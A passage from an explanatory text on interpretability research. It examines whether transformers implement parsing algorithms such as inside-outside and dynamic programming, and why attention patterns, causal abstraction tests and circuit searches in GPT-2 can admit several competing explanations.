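- the whole string: 0.3 × 1 × 0.075 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225 + 0.0075 = 0.03

The outside probability β(X, i, j) is the probability of producing everything except the span, with X in its place. It is 1 for the whole string, and the algorithm works down from there to shorter spans. It is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for "cabinet keys" and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "rusty cabinet". Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives 0.0225 for "cabinet keys" and 0.0075 for "rusty cabinet". These are 75% and 25% of the string's total probability of 0.03, so "rusty" probably describes the keys rather than the cabinet.

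Outside probabilities also predict hidden words. In "rusty ___ keys", the outside probability of the gap is 0.06 for a noun and 0.015 for an adjective. Multiplying these by the word probabilities and rescaling gives "cabinet" and "keys" 40% each and "rusty" 20%. No other method can do better on text from this grammar, and in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) prove the same for probabilistic context-free grammars in general. A model like BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, would therefore benefit from running the algorithm or something close to it.

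### Probing for an algorithm's variables

Zhao and colleagues first asked whether a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm. They built a transformer that computes inside probabilities in the first half of its layers, starting with short spans and handling slightly longer ones at each layer, and outside probabilities in the second half. Each layer needs one attention head for each grammar symbol. For a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, with about 1,600 symbols, and sentences of 25 words, the transformer needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and hidden states of 80,000 numbers. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers.

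An approximate version keeps only the most frequent symbols and lets them share attention heads. It needs 15 heads per layer and, for a 25-word sentence, hidden states of 1,275 numbers. Its average parsing score per sentence is 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm. But it still needs 51 layers for that sentence, so the construction does not show that a model as shallow as BERT could run the algorithm in this way.

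The researchers then trained BERT-type models on text generated from the English grammar, in which word meanings give no clue to the structure. They trained probes to take the hidden states of a span's first and last words and predict the span's probability of being a phrase, relative to that of the most probable span in the sentence. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values on Penn Treebank sentences, for a linear probe and for one with a small hidden layer.

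| Words in the span | 12-layer model, linear | 12-layer model, hidden layer | 3-layer model, linear | 3-layer model, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Most earlier probes tested for labels that linguists assign to sentences, whereas this one tests for a quantity that a particular algorithm computes, so it bears on both what the models encode and which algorithm they run. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models carry out a form of approximate parsing related to the inside-outside algorithm.

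The correlations do not establish that the model runs the algorithm, because a span's probability is a fact about the sentence that any good parsing method would approximate. The three-layer model is evidence against the constructed version in particular. That version needs about nine layers just to compute the inside probabilities of ten-word spans, yet the three-layer model encodes the probabilities of such spans almost as well as the 12-layer model does. A more specific test would probe for inside and outside probabilities separately and check whether those of short spans appear in earlier layers than those of long ones. The probe with a hidden layer was less selective than the linear one in a control task, so some of its advantage may come from its own capacity.

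Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied GPT-type models on harder grammars. Their strings are made up of the symbols 1, 2 and 3, are often hundreds of symbols long, and are so ambiguous locally that a reader cannot group neighbouring symbols without considering the rest of the string. The usual way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves short spans first, stores the results and combines them to solve longer spans. For example, if the stored results show that the first four symbols can form a B and the next five can form a C, the rule A → B C means that all nine can form an A.

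The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 small and tested two predictions. The first was that the model stores which phrase ends at a given symbol. A linear probe applied at the ends of phrases recovered this almost exactly. The second was that the model combines two neighbouring phrases by attending from the end of the later one to the end of the earlier one. After the researchers subtracted the average attention for each distance, the attention heads favoured these pairs of positions.

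Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. They also say that identifying the specific version is nearly impossible, because dynamic programming can fill in its stored results in exponentially many orders. Their claim is therefore about a family of algorithms.

One of their comparisons weakens even the broader claim. They trained a variant in which each head always spreads its attention evenly over a fixed number of preceding symbols, so it cannot single out the ends of phrases. The table gives results for the hardest grammar, showing how often a linear probe with access to the whole string identified the phrase containing a symbol. Level 2 phrases are the largest.

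| Model | Level 6 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with rotary position encoding | 100 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT with fixed, even attention | 100 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT with random weights | 71.3 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

The variant encodes the phrases just as well without the attention pattern that dynamic programming seemed to require. But it matches the grammar's probabilities less closely than the model with rotary encoding, so flexible attention helps with prediction. Both studies rely on probes and attention patterns, and interventions would be needed to test whether flexible attention helps by combining stored phrases.

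### Different attention patterns, same answers

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much one can learn about an algorithm from an attention pattern. They used strings of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. The textbook method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. One would expect a transformer to have a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

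Another method is to add up vectors for all the brackets so that matched pairs cancel. Suppose an attention head reads the string "[()" and copies the vector (1, 0) from "[", (0, 1) from "(" and (0, −1) from ")". The model then rescales the head's output to length 1.

| Attention pattern | Weight on "[" | Weight on "(" | Weight on ")" | Sum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
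| Even | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (1/3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mostly on the matched pair | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |

All three patterns lead to the correct prediction, "]". A reader who saw only the last pattern might think the model had missed the relevant bracket. When several brackets are open, each depth can have its own coordinates, and the next feed-forward layer can pick out the deepest one.

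Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers whose first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. They proved that this cancellation, in which a matched pair has no net effect on later predictions, is the essential requirement for such a model to be right on strings of any length. Very different attention patterns meet this requirement, including completely even attention. Models they restricted to even attention reached over 99% accuracy on the bracket language.

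Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on one string. The average squared difference between models was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to encode only type and depth, so the variation depends heavily on how constrained the rest of the network is.

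They also proved that a single weight matrix can be uninformative. One can delete weights from a large enough random transformer to approximate either of two transformers that behave differently, while keeping any one chosen matrix the same in both pruned versions. An attention pattern that looks meaningful may also be irrelevant to the model's task. In models trained to copy a string of brackets, some heads attended to closing brackets, which does not help with copying because the residual stream already holds each symbol.

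These results are evidence against inferring a model's algorithm from one component, but the invented example shows how an intervention can help distinguish between algorithms. Setting the vector from ")" to zero has no effect if attention is stack-like, but if attention is even, it leaves "(" unmatched, so the model predicts ")" instead of "]". Wen and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict attempts to trace the whole circuit of a particular model.

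### Causal abstraction

To claim that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher has to say which activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. Call this mapping τ. It is consistent if one gets the same result by running the network for a step and then translating its state as by translating the state first and then running the algorithm:

τ(network step applied to h) = algorithm step applied to τ(h)

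Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's internal state on one input with its state on another. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, and a score of 1 means that the two matched on every swap tested.

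Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They used networks so small that they could enumerate the candidates. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They approached it from both directions:

- Starting with the network, they listed its circuits and kept those that computed XOR without error on their own. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit.
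- Starting with two candidate algorithms, they searched all groups of neurons for ones that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange accuracy of 1.

Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. Both algorithms also matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place. All these competing explanations were for the same behaviour in the same trained network.

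An even simpler invented network shows how the mapping contributes to this. It computes h = x + 2y from its inputs x and y, and outputs 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5, which gives XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "x or y" and "x and y", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "only x" and "only y", and outputs 1 if either is true. The last two columns of the table match each algorithm's variables to values of h.

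| Inputs x, y | h | Output | "x or y", "x and y" | "only x", "only y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| None | 1.5 | 1 | not needed | 1, 1 |
| None | −1 | 0 | 0, 1 | not needed |

Suppose a researcher wants to set "only y" to 1 while "only x" is also 1. No input produces this combination, so the researcher assigns it to h = 1.5, where the network happens to output 1, as the algorithm predicts. With enough such assignments, every intervention succeeds for both algorithms. This works for any algorithm that gives the right answers, as long as every input has its own hidden state and enough unused states give each output. If the mapping can be arbitrary, a perfect score is almost no evidence of what the network does.

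### Alternative circuits in GPT-2

A language model is far too large for an exhaustive search, so Chen and colleagues used a method that looks for one alternative at a time. It learns a score l(e) for every connection e, which determines the probability σ(l(e)) of keeping it. After finding a circuit R, they repeat the search with an added penalty for reusing its connections:

penalty = (1 / number of connections in the model) × Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the connections in R

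Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that choose between two names to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Two random selections of those sizes from the model's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance predicts. Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. On the six BLiMP sets they used, pairs of circuits shared between 5% and 8% of their connections.

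The circuits do not seem to be independent copies of the same mechanism. When Chen and colleagues removed the 1,158 connections of one circuit, the remaining model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained over 90% of the other circuit. The search rewards circuits whose removal has this effect, but the result still means that one cannot predict what a circuit contributes when the rest of the model is running from how well it performs with everything else set to zero.

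Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that shared only 11 connections. Those 11 alone were over 90% accurate, and just three of them reached 86.7%. These three connect the input to the first feed-forward layer, that layer to attention head 10.7, and that head to the output.

This chain probably solves the task differently from the 26-head circuit described earlier. In that circuit, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Here, the chain supplies only the content that the head copies and nothing that directs its attention, so the head should attend evenly. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more, and the chain would be counting names. Prompts in which both names occur twice would test this, because counting would no longer favour either name.

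Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are unnecessary. When they excluded all three, their searches on the whole task found only circuits with about 52% accuracy, but their searches on each of two prompt types separately still succeeded. The prompt types differ in which of the two names comes first. Within one type, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the first name, or the second, without detecting which one is repeated. The searches on single prompt types are therefore weaker evidence against a shared core than the searches on the whole task.

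Other methods also produced unstable circuits. One gave different results when the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which it checked the attention heads, and another did so when they replaced the names in the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid realisation among many but still has a real causal role.

### Component lists and algorithms

The circuits in GPT-2 are lists of connections. Describing an algorithm also requires specifying what each part represents and how one step produces the next. Two circuits with little overlap may implement the same algorithm, and one circuit may fit several algorithms, as happened in the XOR network. Low overlap is therefore evidence against a unique set of components, but it does not establish whether the model has more than one way of solving the task.

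The three-step account of the agreement circuit remained true of Pythia-1b when a different attention head began carrying grammatical number during training. The researchers who found a set of 18 neurons and one head did not make the much stronger claim that those particular components are the agreement circuit.

Researchers can reduce the number of competing explanations by restricting the mapping, for example by requiring each variable to have its own neurons or its own direction in a hidden state. This rules out both mappings in the invented XOR example, because they put two variables into a single number. The finding that one direction in Pythia-1b's head L13H7 carries grammatical number still holds under this restriction. But Méloux and colleagues searched for matches in groups of neurons and still found two algorithms that fitted perfectly. A strict rule can also exclude the right explanation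 if a model stores a variable nonlinearly.

A stricter standard for the output has a similar effect. Using one search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. But the additional connections may serve other parts of the prediction, so greater agreement between searches does not guarantee a better explanation of the original task.

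Researchers can also require an explanation to work on new inputs. Wen and colleagues trained models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Models that had looked equally good differed on the long strings, and those in which matched pairs cancelled less completely tended to do worse. Adding a training penalty for incomplete cancellation improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to search for circuits. They average gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, which reduces the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, the heads this method ranked highest for the two-name task were all in the known circuit.

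By this standard, the agreement circuit holds up on relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences but not on prompts with an added adverb, and the proposal that Pythia-1b copies the first noun's number fails. The three-step account of the two-name task has not yet been shown to hold for prompts that repeat both names. However, if two algorithms give the same output for every possible input, as a perfect stack and a perfect cancelling sum do, only an intervention can tell them apart.

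The remaining option is to accept several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict what the network does or let someone control it, and they also discuss requiring it to pass several complementary tests. Some descriptions do not compete, because they explain different behaviours or differ in how much detail they leave out. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's claim about dynamic programming covers algorithms that do the calculations in many different orders.

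If several descriptions of a model's algorithm are acceptable, the results of successful interventions still hold. Reversing number in BERT's hidden states changes the verb regardless of how many circuits researchers can identify in the model. But they can't assume that a circuit is the only one because a search returned only one. For the choice of the subject among several nouns, researchers do not yet have even one complete candidate algorithm to test.
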